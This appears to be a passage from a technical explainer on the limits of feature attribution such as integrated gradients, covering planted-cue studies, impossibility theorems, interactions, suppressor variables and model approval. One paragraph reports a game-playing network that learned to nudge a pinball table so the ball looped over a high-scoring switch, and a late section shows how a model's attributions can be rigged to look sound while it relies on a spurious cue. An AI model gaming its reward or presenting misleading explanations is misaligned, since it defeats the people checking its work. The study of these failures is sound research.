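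Nobody had noticed that this text was correlated with horses. When the researchers cut it out, the older classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Pasting the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this kind of fault a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing them.

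Examining heatmaps individually takes too long for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to group them:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in a class.
2. Group the images with similar attributions, using a clustering method that also indicates how many distinct groups there are.
3. Inspect a few images from each group and judge whether the model's strategy is sound.

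For horses and the older classifier, this produced four groups. The scores were on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The remaining two groups had high scores on the source text, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

The method also revealed that the neural network used a cue people had missed. Because this network accepts only square images, the software adds padding around other shapes. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on it.

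The source text formed two groups, one for each shape of photograph, so the clustering evidently depends on where the scores are. It probably works best for cues that stay in one place, such as a border or a corner. A ruler that could lie anywhere in a photograph might not form a group. A person still has to recognise a bad strategy in step 3, but judges a handful of groups instead of thousands of images.

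An input that the model ignores can also be a clue. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Late in training, its attributions no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers looked at its games and found that it was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely.

### Planting cues to measure detection

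Successes like these don't show how often attributions miss a cue, because nobody can report a cue that everyone missed. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in training images and checked whether several explanation methods, including IG, revealed them (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

The three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying a dog's breed. The cues were a small hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. For example, the tag "MGH" appeared only on hand X-rays of children before puberty.

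To be certain which models relied on the cues, the team took images that lacked the cue and that a model assigned to another class, added the cue, and measured how often the model switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue and class.

To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They calculated four measures:

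- **Known cue:** the spurious model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the spurious model's heatmap for an image without the cue, compared with a normal model's heatmap for the same image. A high value is bad, because the heatmap gives a reviewer no reason to suspect the spurious model.
- **False alarm:** a normal model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with the spurious model's. A high value is bad.
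- **False alarm against the ideal:** a normal model's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with the ideal heatmap for a spurious model. A high value is again bad.

The table gives the results for IG with a black baseline.

| Task | Cue | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Tag | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | Tag | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
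| Dog breeds | Tag | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Hand X-rays | Blur | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 | – |
| Knee X-rays | Blur | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.33 | – |
| Dog breeds | Blur | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.47 | – |

When the cue was a visible tag and the image contained it, IG usually highlighted the tag. The results for stripes were similar. IG did badly on the blur, even though the models certainly relied on it and the images contained it.

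The black baseline may partly explain this. Much of the background in an X-ray is close to black, so IG assigns it little attribution. The ideal heatmap is also questionable for this cue, because it highlights the whole background, while a model might detect blur from a few soft edges. Even so, a reviewer who sees scattered scores across a background is unlikely to conclude that the model responds to its sharpness.

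Cues of this kind also occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks trained to detect a single property, such as sharpness, could separate COVID-19 X-rays from others. Sharpness and contrast each separated the classes in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. This method can find cues that have no location in the image, but someone has to choose the property to test, and the results don't show whether a particular model uses it.

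The test images for the 500 heatmaps that clinicians reviewed also came from COVIDx. If a network relied on sharpness, its attribution scores might well be high along the edges of bones. Clinicians could then correctly judge that its logic was wrong but still misidentify the cue.

### Interpreting the unknown-cue scores

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue measure that attributions do not reveal a tag or a stripe to someone who isn't looking for it. The numbers don't clearly support this. The paper defines a high value as the bad result, but IG's values for the tag were only 0.35 to 0.39. Taken literally, such weak similarity means that the spurious model's heatmaps look quite different from a normal model's, even when the tag is missing. Guided backpropagation, another method in the study, had values of 0.64 to 0.75, which fit the conclusion better.

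The low values don't show that IG would alert a reviewer either, because the heatmaps of two normal models with different random seeds might differ just as much. If the similarity between normal models were around 0.35, the planted tag would have made no noticeable difference, whereas if it were 0.8, the tag would have changed the heatmaps a great deal. The team could have made this comparison, since they trained five models of each kind, but the paper doesn't report it.

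Even a large difference would be of little practical use, because a reviewer normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with. If they had a model they knew was clean, they could just use that one. The reviewer has to recognise from a single set of heatmaps that something is wrong, and comparing pairs of heatmaps can't measure how well people do this.

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when an attribution highlights a cue that the model does not rely on. We can judge how serious this problem is by comparing the "known cue" column of the table with the last column. Both measure how closely a heatmap matches the ideal one for a spurious model, the first for models that rely on the tag and the last for models that don't.

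For hand X-rays the values are 0.67 and 0.46, so the heatmaps distinguish the two kinds of model to some extent. For knees the gap is only 0.06. For dogs the values are 0.79 and 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. By this measure, a reviewer who found a tag highlighted in a dog photograph would learn almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

This is consistent with the axiom that a feature gets a score of zero if the output never depends on it, because the study counts a model as normal if its answer rarely switches when someone adds the tag. The tag may still move the probabilities a little. It can also affect the output for the dim images between the black baseline and the full image, which are unlike the training data. A black baseline also favours bright features such as white lettering. Since heatmaps usually show scores relative to the highest one in the image,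 a weak effect can look strong.

A reviewer can reduce the last problem by looking at the scores themselves. A tag with a total score of 0.01 accounts for only one percentage point of probability, however bright it looks. The other problems require a perturbation test, which is easy for a visible tag because the reviewer can cover it and run the model again.

### What people did with the explanations

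Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, most of them with some form of explanation, and rated whether they would recommend using the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues.

The study's only attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. The study did not test IG, but it also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

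| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group without a warning clearly rejected the spurious models. Among those with a warning, only the TCAV group did. TCAV has an advantage because a person must name the suspected concept before the method can test it.

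The attributions were still of some use. Participants without any explanation gave both kinds of model a 4, while those with SmoothGrad gave the spurious models a 3, and the paper marks this lower rating as statistically significant. The heatmaps seem to have made people more doubtful without convincing them that the model was defective, and a rating of 3 would not keep a bad model out of use. A warning did not change the median ratings with SmoothGrad, which is surprising if the main obstacle was not knowing about the cue. Perhaps many participants couldn't tell from a heatmap how much a model relied on a cue, even when they knew to look for one. IG's heatmaps look different from SmoothGrad's, so people might do better or worse with them.

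### Training a classifier on attributions

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply to this work, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions contain information about unknown cues that people fail to notice. They replaced the human reviewer with a second model, trained to decide from a single explanation whether the explained model relied on a spurious cue. They tested three kinds of explanation and used IG for the attributions.

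The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, the team trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on attributions from 70 models of each kind and tested it on attributions from the other 30 of each kind, using images it had not been trained on. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

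The table shows the results for IG on dSprites. In the last two columns the images do not contain the cue.

| Cue | All images (%) | Cue's class, no cue (%) | Other classes, no cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80 | 84 | 59 |
| Stripe | 83 | 90 | 69 |
| Noise | 72 | 86 | 61 |

On 3dshapes, accuracy was at least 98 per cent in every column for every cue. A single attribution was enough to identify a spurious model almost every time, even when the image lacked the cue and came from a class that had never been paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps.

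They also criticise the similarity measures from the earlier study. In a test with artificial heatmaps, those that highlighted exactly the right features scored 1.00 on the known-cue measure, but pure noise scored 0.97. On the unknown-cue measure, both scored 0.99 or more. Their own classifier was right 82 per cent of the time with the ideal heatmaps and 51 per cent with noise. These results are a good reason not to rely on the similarity measures, but the criticism may not apply fully to the earlier numbers. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two images of random noise, so the two teams presumably prepared their heatmaps differently.

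The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles sound opposed. One found that people don't reliably detect an unexpected cue from explanations, and the other found that attributions can still contain a trace of it. The trace is hard to use, because the classifier had to learn from dozens of models that relied on the same cue. Anyone who could train those models would already know what to look for, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that the classifier never received a description of it. The spurious and clean models also differed in their training data, so the classifier may have detected a side effect of training rather than reliance on the cue. The images were of simple shapes, which are far easier than X-rays.

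It would be more useful to train a classifier on many different planted cues and test it on a new kind, but Cardozo and colleagues did not try this.

Both studies used images. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with cues planted in text. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, how well an attribution method worked depended on the task, the cue and other properties of the dataset. A good result for IG on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. A developer can test IG on their own task by planting a cue in the data, training a model on it, and seeing whether colleagues who don't know about the cue can find it from the attributions.

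### The cue has to be in the input or the baseline

If a cue is missing from both the input and the baseline, IG gives it a score of zero. In the skin-cancer example, the model $x_2$, which uses only the ruler, misses a cancer photographed without one, $(1,0)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions are $(0,0)$. They correctly show that the model doesn't use the lesion, but they don't reveal that it relies on the ruler.

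With a baseline that contains the cue, its absence can get a score. From the baseline $(1,1)$, the ruler's score is

$$(0-1)\times 1=-1,$$

so the missing ruler accounts for the whole fall in the output from 1 to 0. If expected gradients draws its baselines equally from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the score is −0.5. In a real photograph this negative score would fall on whatever is in the place where the baseline image has a ruler, such as bare skin. The reviewer would have to work out why the skin there counts against cancer.

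The COVID-19 study shows the same limitation. All the baselines were COVID-negative X-rays, so integrated gradients could give a score to arrows that appeared only in the positive source, but not to their absence from a negative image. Similarly, the attributions did not highlight the shoulders in a negative X-ray until the researchers moved the shoulders to the top of the picture.

A reviewer therefore needs to inspect images that contain the cue. If a share $q$ of the images contain it, the probability that none of $n$ randomly chosen images do is $(1-q)^n$. The source text appears in a fifth of the horse photographs, so a reviewer who inspects ten has only an 11 per cent chance of missing it. If a cue appears in one image in a hundred, the chance of missing it in ten images is 90 per cent, and the reviewer would need about 300 images to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Even a reviewer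 who inspects an image with the cue may not notice it. Adebayo and colleagues add that the attribution has to explain the class that goes with the cue. A reviewer who examined only hand X-rays of teenagers would have no reason to suspect the tag on those of younger children.

### Tracing a prediction to the training images

A cue that is missing from the inspected image may still be in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep. They left the validation and test images unchanged. The network learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep as cows when the square was missing.

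For one of these mistakes, a Grad-CAM heatmap mainly highlighted the sheep. A reviewer might conclude that the network was looking at the right thing and had simply found the sheep hard to recognise. The square was not in the picture, so the heatmap could not highlight it. Bacha and George then traced the prediction to its sources:

1. For the test image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. This gives the direction in which training on that image would change the model.
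2. Do the same for every training image, and score each by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A high positive score means that training on one image would also reduce the loss on the other, and a negative score means that it would increase it.
3. Pick the training images with the most extreme scores.
4. Compute how each pixel of those images affects the score, and display the result as a heatmap.

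The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and in these images the highest pixel scores were on the square.

Tracing reveals a cue that no heatmap of the test image could show, but this comparison slightly overstates its advantage. Grad-CAM or IG might also have highlighted the square if the researchers had applied them to a training image of a sheep, where the square was present. Tracing adds a way to choose which of thousands of training images to look at. It requires the training data, which people who use someone else's model often don't have. Even when tracing finds the right images, people may still miss the cue.

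Validation data would have exposed this fault. The validation images had no squares, so accuracy on sheep would have been poor and a developer would have known to investigate. A second experiment by Bacha and George is closer to a case that validation data would miss. They trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and put a coloured square on a varying share of the dog images. As the share grew, the networks soon began to classify ships with a square as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without a square until nearly all the training dogs had one. Over much of the range of shares, a held-out set without squares would therefore have given little sign of the fault.

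Tracing also worked here, and the heatmaps of the training images highlighted the square more as the networks relied on it more. But the researchers started from ship images to which they had added the square themselves. Without such an image, or a mistake to explain, a developer would not have known which prediction to trace.

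## What attributions cannot settle about a model's behaviour

People who inspect attributions may overlook a planted cue. Even if a reviewer already suspects the right feature, has its exact score and reads it carefully, the score can still be compatible with opposite kinds of behaviour. Researchers have proved this for IG and many related methods, and a model with a single feature is enough to show why.

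### A zero score for a feature that matters

Consider a model with the output

$$F(x)=4x(1-x),$$

a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is 0 at the baseline, climbs to 1 halfway along the path and falls back to 0 at the input. By completeness, the feature's score is $F(1)-F(0)=0$. The gradient, $4-8x$, is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, and the two halves cancel. At the input it is −4, so the feature matters a good deal there. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36.

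This is a simpler counterexample to the remark by Mudrakarta and colleagues that influential variables always get some attribution. The earlier counterexample needed two features that affected each other, but this one needs only a single feature.

The converse does hold, since a feature that the model ignores everywhere gets a score of zero. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish this condition from two weaker ones: the model ignores the feature in a small region around the input, or the gradient at the input is zero. We can infer nothing about the IG score from a zero gradient at the input, the weakest condition. At $x=0.5$, for example, the gradient of the function above is zero, but the score is $F(0.5)-F(0)=1$.

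Mudrakarta and colleagues left out questions that got the same top answer when empty. A similar rule would exclude the one-feature example, but adding a second feature avoids this exclusion. The model $2x_1(1-x_1)+x_2/2$ outputs 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 0.5 at the input $(1,1)$. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5, yet halving $x_1$ would double the output to 1.

Computing attributions for a whole dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the data contain only the inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,2)$, and the model is $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. With a baseline of zeros, $x_1$ gets a score of zero on all three inputs. In the first two, $x_1$ equals its baseline value, and in the third, the positive and negative gradients for $x_1$ cancel along the path. But the output is 2 at $(0,2)$ and 1 at $(1,2)$, so the model depends on $x_1$ within the data.

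*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives a similar example for SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values. The data lie on a ring, and one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, even though the model depends on that feature. A developer who drops features with low average SHAP values could therefore remove one that the model uses.

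### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove a general result about what anyone can infer from such scores. It concerns yes/no questions about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether the output rises when a feature increases slightly. A test is any rule that takes the attribution and answers yes or no, possibly with some randomness. Two numbers measure its quality:

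- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability that the test answers yes, over all models for which yes is correct. (This is the statistical term and has nothing to do with the axioms called sensitivity.)
- **Specificity** is the lowest probability that the test answers no, over all models for which no is correct.

A perfect test would score 1 on both. A biased coin that comes up "yes" 70 per cent of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem states that if the attribution method is complete and linear, then for every test

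$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

so no test based only on the attribution has a better guarantee than a coin. IG and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its output elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. The second is that the baseline lies outside the small neighbourhood that the question is about. If the method averages over many baselines, only some of them need to lie outside it.

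The proof uses models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature:

$$F(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n).$$

For such a model, IG gives feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$, where $x'_j$ is its baseline value. Any other method that is complete and linear, and gives ignored features a score of zero, must do the same, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, derive from the axioms. The score depends on $f_j$ at only two points. The argument then goes as follows:

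1. Choose a model $F$ for which the answer to the question is yes.
2. Construct a model $G$ with the same values at the input and the baseline, but with the opposite behaviour near the input, so that the answer is no. The two assumptions ensure that this is possible.
3. Both models have the same attribution, so the test answers yes with the same probability, $p$, for both.
4. Because $F$ is one of the models for which yes is correct, sensitivity is at most $p$. Because $G$ is one of those for which no is correct, specificity is at most $1-p$. The two therefore sum to at most 1.

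The functions $4x(1-x)$ and $-4x(1-x)$ both have an IG score of zero at $x=1$, but their slopes there are −4 and 4, respectively.

The plain gradient at the input distinguishes these two. IG does not, because it measures what the feature contributed between the baseline and the input.

### Simple models can mislead too

The theorem matters because IG can mislead even for simple functions, not only for contrived models. For $4x(1-x)$ with a baseline of 0, the IG score is positive for every input between 0 and 1, because the output is always higher than at the baseline. But above 0.5 the output falls as the feature increases, so if inputs are spread evenly over the range, the score has the wrong sign for half of them.

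For images, how much this matters also depends on what counts as a feature. Changing one pixel slightly usually has a tiny effect on the output, and the direction of that effect may be close to arbitrary. A reviewer wants to know about a hospital tag or a ruler, which covers many pixels. The theorem still applies if the whole tag is treated as a single feature, but attributions can do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. When researchers planted visible tags, IG usually highlighted them.

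### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In outline:

1. Choose a feature, the changes to consider, and what would count as a yes.
2. Draw many changed inputs at random from those one has decided to consider.
3. Run the model on each.
4. Answer the question from the outputs.

Testing each feature separately is practical for a model with few features. Testing every pixel in a 50,000-pixel photograph would take far more computation, so someone would have to choose which parts to test.

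The number of runs needed depends on the question. Suppose we want to know how often a question-answering model keeps its answer when we replace the noun with one drawn at random from a long list. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the observed share will be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if the number of independent draws is at least

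$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, $n$ is 738. This holds for every model, including functions so irregular that attributions are useless.

But the guarantee covers only an average over the chosen list. A single noun on the list could still make the model fail, and the guarantee doesn't apply to nouns outside the list. To learn whether any noun on the list causes a failure, one has to try them all or assume that similar nouns have similar effects. Repeated querying therefore closes a coverage gap only if someone thinks to include inputs from it.

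### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case. It uses a test's lowest sensitivity and specificity over a whole class of models, so a test could be right about nearly every network that training produces and still score no better than random guessing. The theorem rules out trusting the attribution without knowing something else about the model.

One useful thing to know is how sharply the model curves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that the attributions of a complete, linear method that gives ignored features zero can be written as

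$$\text{gradient}\times(\text{input}-\text{baseline})+\text{a remainder}.$$

If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the size of the remainder has an upper bound that grows with the model's curvature and the number of features. For a linear model the remainder is zero, and the attribution correctly gives the direction of every local effect. For $4x(1-x)$ at the input 1, the gradient term is −4 and the remainder is +4, so the attribution is zero even though the slope is steep. For an image network with thousands of features, the bound may be too loose to be much use.

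Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models that someone considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if the models that also match it form a less complex class, meaning one less able to fit random labels. By this definition, the gradient at an input is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's gradients must be limited in size and change gradually.

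Günther and colleagues' argument seems to extend to IG with a single baseline. They did not analyse IG, but they suggest that it might behave differently because its path covers more of the input space. They alter a function in a tiny region around the input, which changes the gradient there but not the outputs at other sampled points. For IG, one can instead alter the function in a thin tube around the path. With two or more features, a line has zero volume in the input space, so randomly sampled points will almost surely miss a thin enough tube. IG therefore also needs an assumption about how smooth the model is.

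They propose that developers either disclose such properties of the model or report explanations that they can show to be stable over a region of inputs. Neither is easy to establish for a large network. Developers can approximate the second by computing IG for several similar inputs and checking that the scores agree. This takes little computation, but it doesn't establish that the scores also agree for the inputs in between.

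The theorem also concerns small changes, while many of the tests in the 2018 study replaced whole words. Changing "symmetrical" to "asymmetrical" is not a small change, and neither word is the baseline. A similar argument still applies, because IG uses only gradients on the line between the baseline and the input. Two models that agree on and around this line will have the same attributions, however much they differ elsewhere. An uncovered input usually lies off that line, so finding its output requires running the model or assuming something about how the model generalises.

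A failure that a developer has confirmed by changing the input still stands, because the theorem covers conclusions drawn from attributions alone. In the 2018 workflow, attributions only suggested which words to change. The evidence came from running the models on the changed questions, so the damage from "in not many words" would have been just as real if the phrase had been chosen at random.

The theorem means that attributions are not guaranteed to suggest better edits than chance, so whether they help has to be tested for each model and task. The evidence so far is mixed. The 2018 control phrases did clearly less damage, but Chen and Besenk found only a small advantage over editing random words. A clean set of attributions is also not a reason to stop testing, because a reviewer who finds no suspicious scores and so makes no edits is relying on the attributions alone, which is the situation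 the theorem describes.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added to these limits. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that LIME and Shapley values for single predictions can fail to detect locally important features, even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking features when two of them carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can differ in which of the two they rely on more, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one model to the next unless it leaves the pair unordered. The proof has been verified in Lean, a proof checker. The result doesn't limit what IG can reveal about one trained model, but it means that a developer should recompute the attributions after retraining instead of reusing the old ranking.

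### Features that act together

IG gives each feature one number, but a feature's effect often depends on other features. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they did not address how features interact or the logic a network uses to combine them.

The phrase "not good" shows why this matters when judging a model. Let $g$ be 1 if a review contains "good" and $n$ be 1 if it contains "not", and suppose a sentiment model computes

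$$F(g,n)=g(1-2n).$$

The model outputs 1 for "good", −1 for "not good", and 0 for "not" alone or an empty review. This logic is sensible, but for "not good", with an empty review as the baseline, IG gives "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0. "Good" scores 0 because its gradient along the path is $1-2\alpha$, which averages zero as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The model does use "good", since deleting it raises the output from −1 to 0, but a reviewer might conclude from the score that the model ignores the word, as the 2017 image model ignored "symmetrical".

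Integrated Hessians scores pairs of features by applying IG to the IG scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, these pair scores are complete, meaning they sum to the total change in output. In the example, the IG score of zero for "good" splits into +0.5 for the word by itself and −0.5 for its combination with "not". The method also distinguishes the three lesion-and-ruler models that IG scored equally, giving them pair scores of 0, 0.25 and −0.25.

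Pair scores still need careful reading. They split the −1 for "not" into −0.5 for its combination with "good" and −0.5 for "not" by itself, although "not" by itself has no effect on the output. Pair scores also depend only on the model's behaviour along the path that IG uses, so they are no better than IG at showing how the model behaves elsewhere.

Deleting the words separately and together measures the interaction more directly:

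$$F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0)=-1-1-0+0=-2.$$

The result means that adding "not" lowers the output by 2 more when "good" is present than when it is absent. A 20-word question has 190 pairs of words, so a developer could test them all with 212 runs, including the full and the empty question. An image with 50,000 pixels has over a billion pairs of pixels, so a developer would again have to choose which pairs to test.

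### Suppressor variables

A high score can be just as hard to interpret as a low one. A reviewer normally suspects wrong logic when a feature that seems unrelated to the answer gets a high score. But a correct model may have good reason to use such a feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study this with a simple example. The right answer, $z$, is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two features:

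$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise unrelated to $z$. The feature $x_2$ contains only noise, so by itself it cannot predict the answer. But $x_1-x_2=z$, so a model that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is always right. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable because it helps the model remove noise from another feature.

In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the brightness of the background might be a good indicator of the lighting but unrelated to cancer. A model could use it to correct its estimate of how dark the lesion is, but a dermatologist who saw a high score on the background would probably suspect a spurious cue.

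With a baseline of zeros, the IG scores are $x_1$ for the first feature and $-x_2$ for the second. If $z=1$ and $\eta=3$, the scores are 4 and −3. The suppressor's score is three times the model's output in magnitude, and it is faithful because the model does subtract 3.

In a more realistic version, the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. With the variances that Wilming and colleagues use in an illustration (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give an accuracy of 87 per cent for the best model using only $x_1$ and 97 per cent for the best model using both features. Ignoring the suppressor would therefore make the model substantially less accurate.

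Wilming and colleagues found that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor some importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark from the same group, found that many popular methods did poorly on such data. Perturbation tests have the same difficulty, because removing $x_2$ or shuffling its values makes the model less accurate, just as removing a spurious cue might. These tests can therefore confirm that a model uses a feature, but not that it is wrong to do so.

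Wilming and colleagues define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the answer, so they count any importance assigned to a suppressor as an error. This definition is too narrow for someone checking a model, who wants to find out what the model uses. Raskutti and colleagues provide terms that help to separate a feature's association with the answer from its use by the model. A suppressor is irrelevant to the answer on its own, relevant to the answer once the other features are known, and relevant to the model's output, but IG addresses only its relevance to the output.

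*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical consequences of attributions to suppressors. They may contradict an expert's expectations even though the model is sound. They may also suggest changing a suppressor to get a different prediction, when changing it would not affect the real outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a way to reduce these attributions. That may help someone who wants to learn about the data, but a developer looking for wrong logic could miss a feature that the model relies on.

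With labelled data, a developer can often tell a suppressor from a spurious cue by checking whether the feature predicts the answer on its own. Magnetic field strength, the spurious cue in SpurBreast, predicted the answer almost perfectly, while a pure suppressor does no better than chance. The check is less conclusive for a feature that plays both roles or predicts the answer only in combination with others.

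Even a legitimate suppressor can cause failures on inputs that the validation data don't cover, because its relation to the other features may not hold there. Suppose a clinic starts lighting the background separately from the skin, so that the noise in the two features is no longer correlated. The model that used both features would then subtract noise that has nothing to do with the lesion. In the numerical example, its accuracy would fall from 97 to 81 per cent, below the 87 per cent it could have achieved by ignoring the background.

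## Relying on attributions for a model in use

A clinic may change its lighting, or start placing rulers beside lesions, long after a model's developer has finished testing. Attributions are a poor basis for approving a model that may face such changes, because they describe only the inputs that someone already has. They can give an early warning when used to monitor a model, but they miss some complete failures. Whether they help people judge single predictions seems to depend on what is wrong with the model.

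### Approving a model

If neither the baseline nor any held-out photograph of skin contains a ruler, the ruler's attribution is zero in every held-out photograph. The lesion-only model $x_1$ and the "either" model $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ then have identical attributions on the held-out set, because both attribute their predictions entirely to the lesion. Once clinics start using rulers, the "either" model will diagnose cancer in every photograph that contains one.

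Inspecting more held-out inputs would not help. A reviewer who checks 300 of them will probably see any cue that appears in at least 1 per cent, but this applies only to inputs from the same source as the held-out data. If the held-out photographs contain no rulers but 5 per cent of the photographs in use do, the model could be wrong on every photograph with a ruler.

Attributions can still give a reviewer good reason to withhold approval, for example if they highlight a doctor's ink mark and a perturbation test confirms that the model relies on it. Finding no such fault is much weaker evidence in the model's favor, and the reviewer still needs data on the kinds of input missing from the validation data.

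Several medical products have run into trouble after narrow validation. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, give these examples:

- IBM validated Watson for Oncology on selected cases from a single institution, which limited how well it worked elsewhere.
- Epic's model for predicting sepsis did much worse in independent tests than in the company's own.
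- Google Health's system for diabetic eye disease was accurate on past data, but nobody had validated it under the conditions in which clinics took and processed their images.

Clean attributions on the original data would not have filled any of these gaps. Reinke and colleagues worked with 92 experts to list common mistakes in validating AI that analyses surgical video, including problems with data, the choice of metrics, and how researchers combine and report results. In one example, the average score over all video frames for a model that outlines surgical instruments hides much lower scores in the two most important phases of the operation. So even when the data include a difficult kind of input, a reviewer should ask for a separate result on it.

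Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software used in health care, has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. This makes the explanation a safeguard during use, which is different from accepting it as proof that the model works on patients missing from its tests. The safeguard depends on clinicians recognising a bad explanation.

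### Manipulated attributions

A developer who wants approval could make a model's attributions look better than the model deserves. As the example of the training penalty showed, a model can get a score of zero for the ruler and still rely on it. A more extreme case is the model

$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_2\,[1-6x_1(1-x_1)].$$

In a real photograph the lesion feature $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the output is $x_2$, which means the model detects rulers and ignores lesions. But on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the gradient for the ruler is $1-6\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which averages to zero. By completeness, the lesion gets the whole score of 1, as it would for a model with the right logic.

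A reviewer can catch this by choosing a different baseline. With $(1,0)$, a lesion without a ruler, the ruler's score is $F(1,1)-F(1,0)=1$. Running the model on a photograph of a ruler alone would also expose it. Reviewers should compute attributions themselves, using baselines the developer did not know beforehand, and run perturbation tests. Accepting the developer's heatmaps could do more harm than having none. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that misleading explanations may raise users' trust in the short term, although repeated errors eventually reduce it.

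### Monitoring a model

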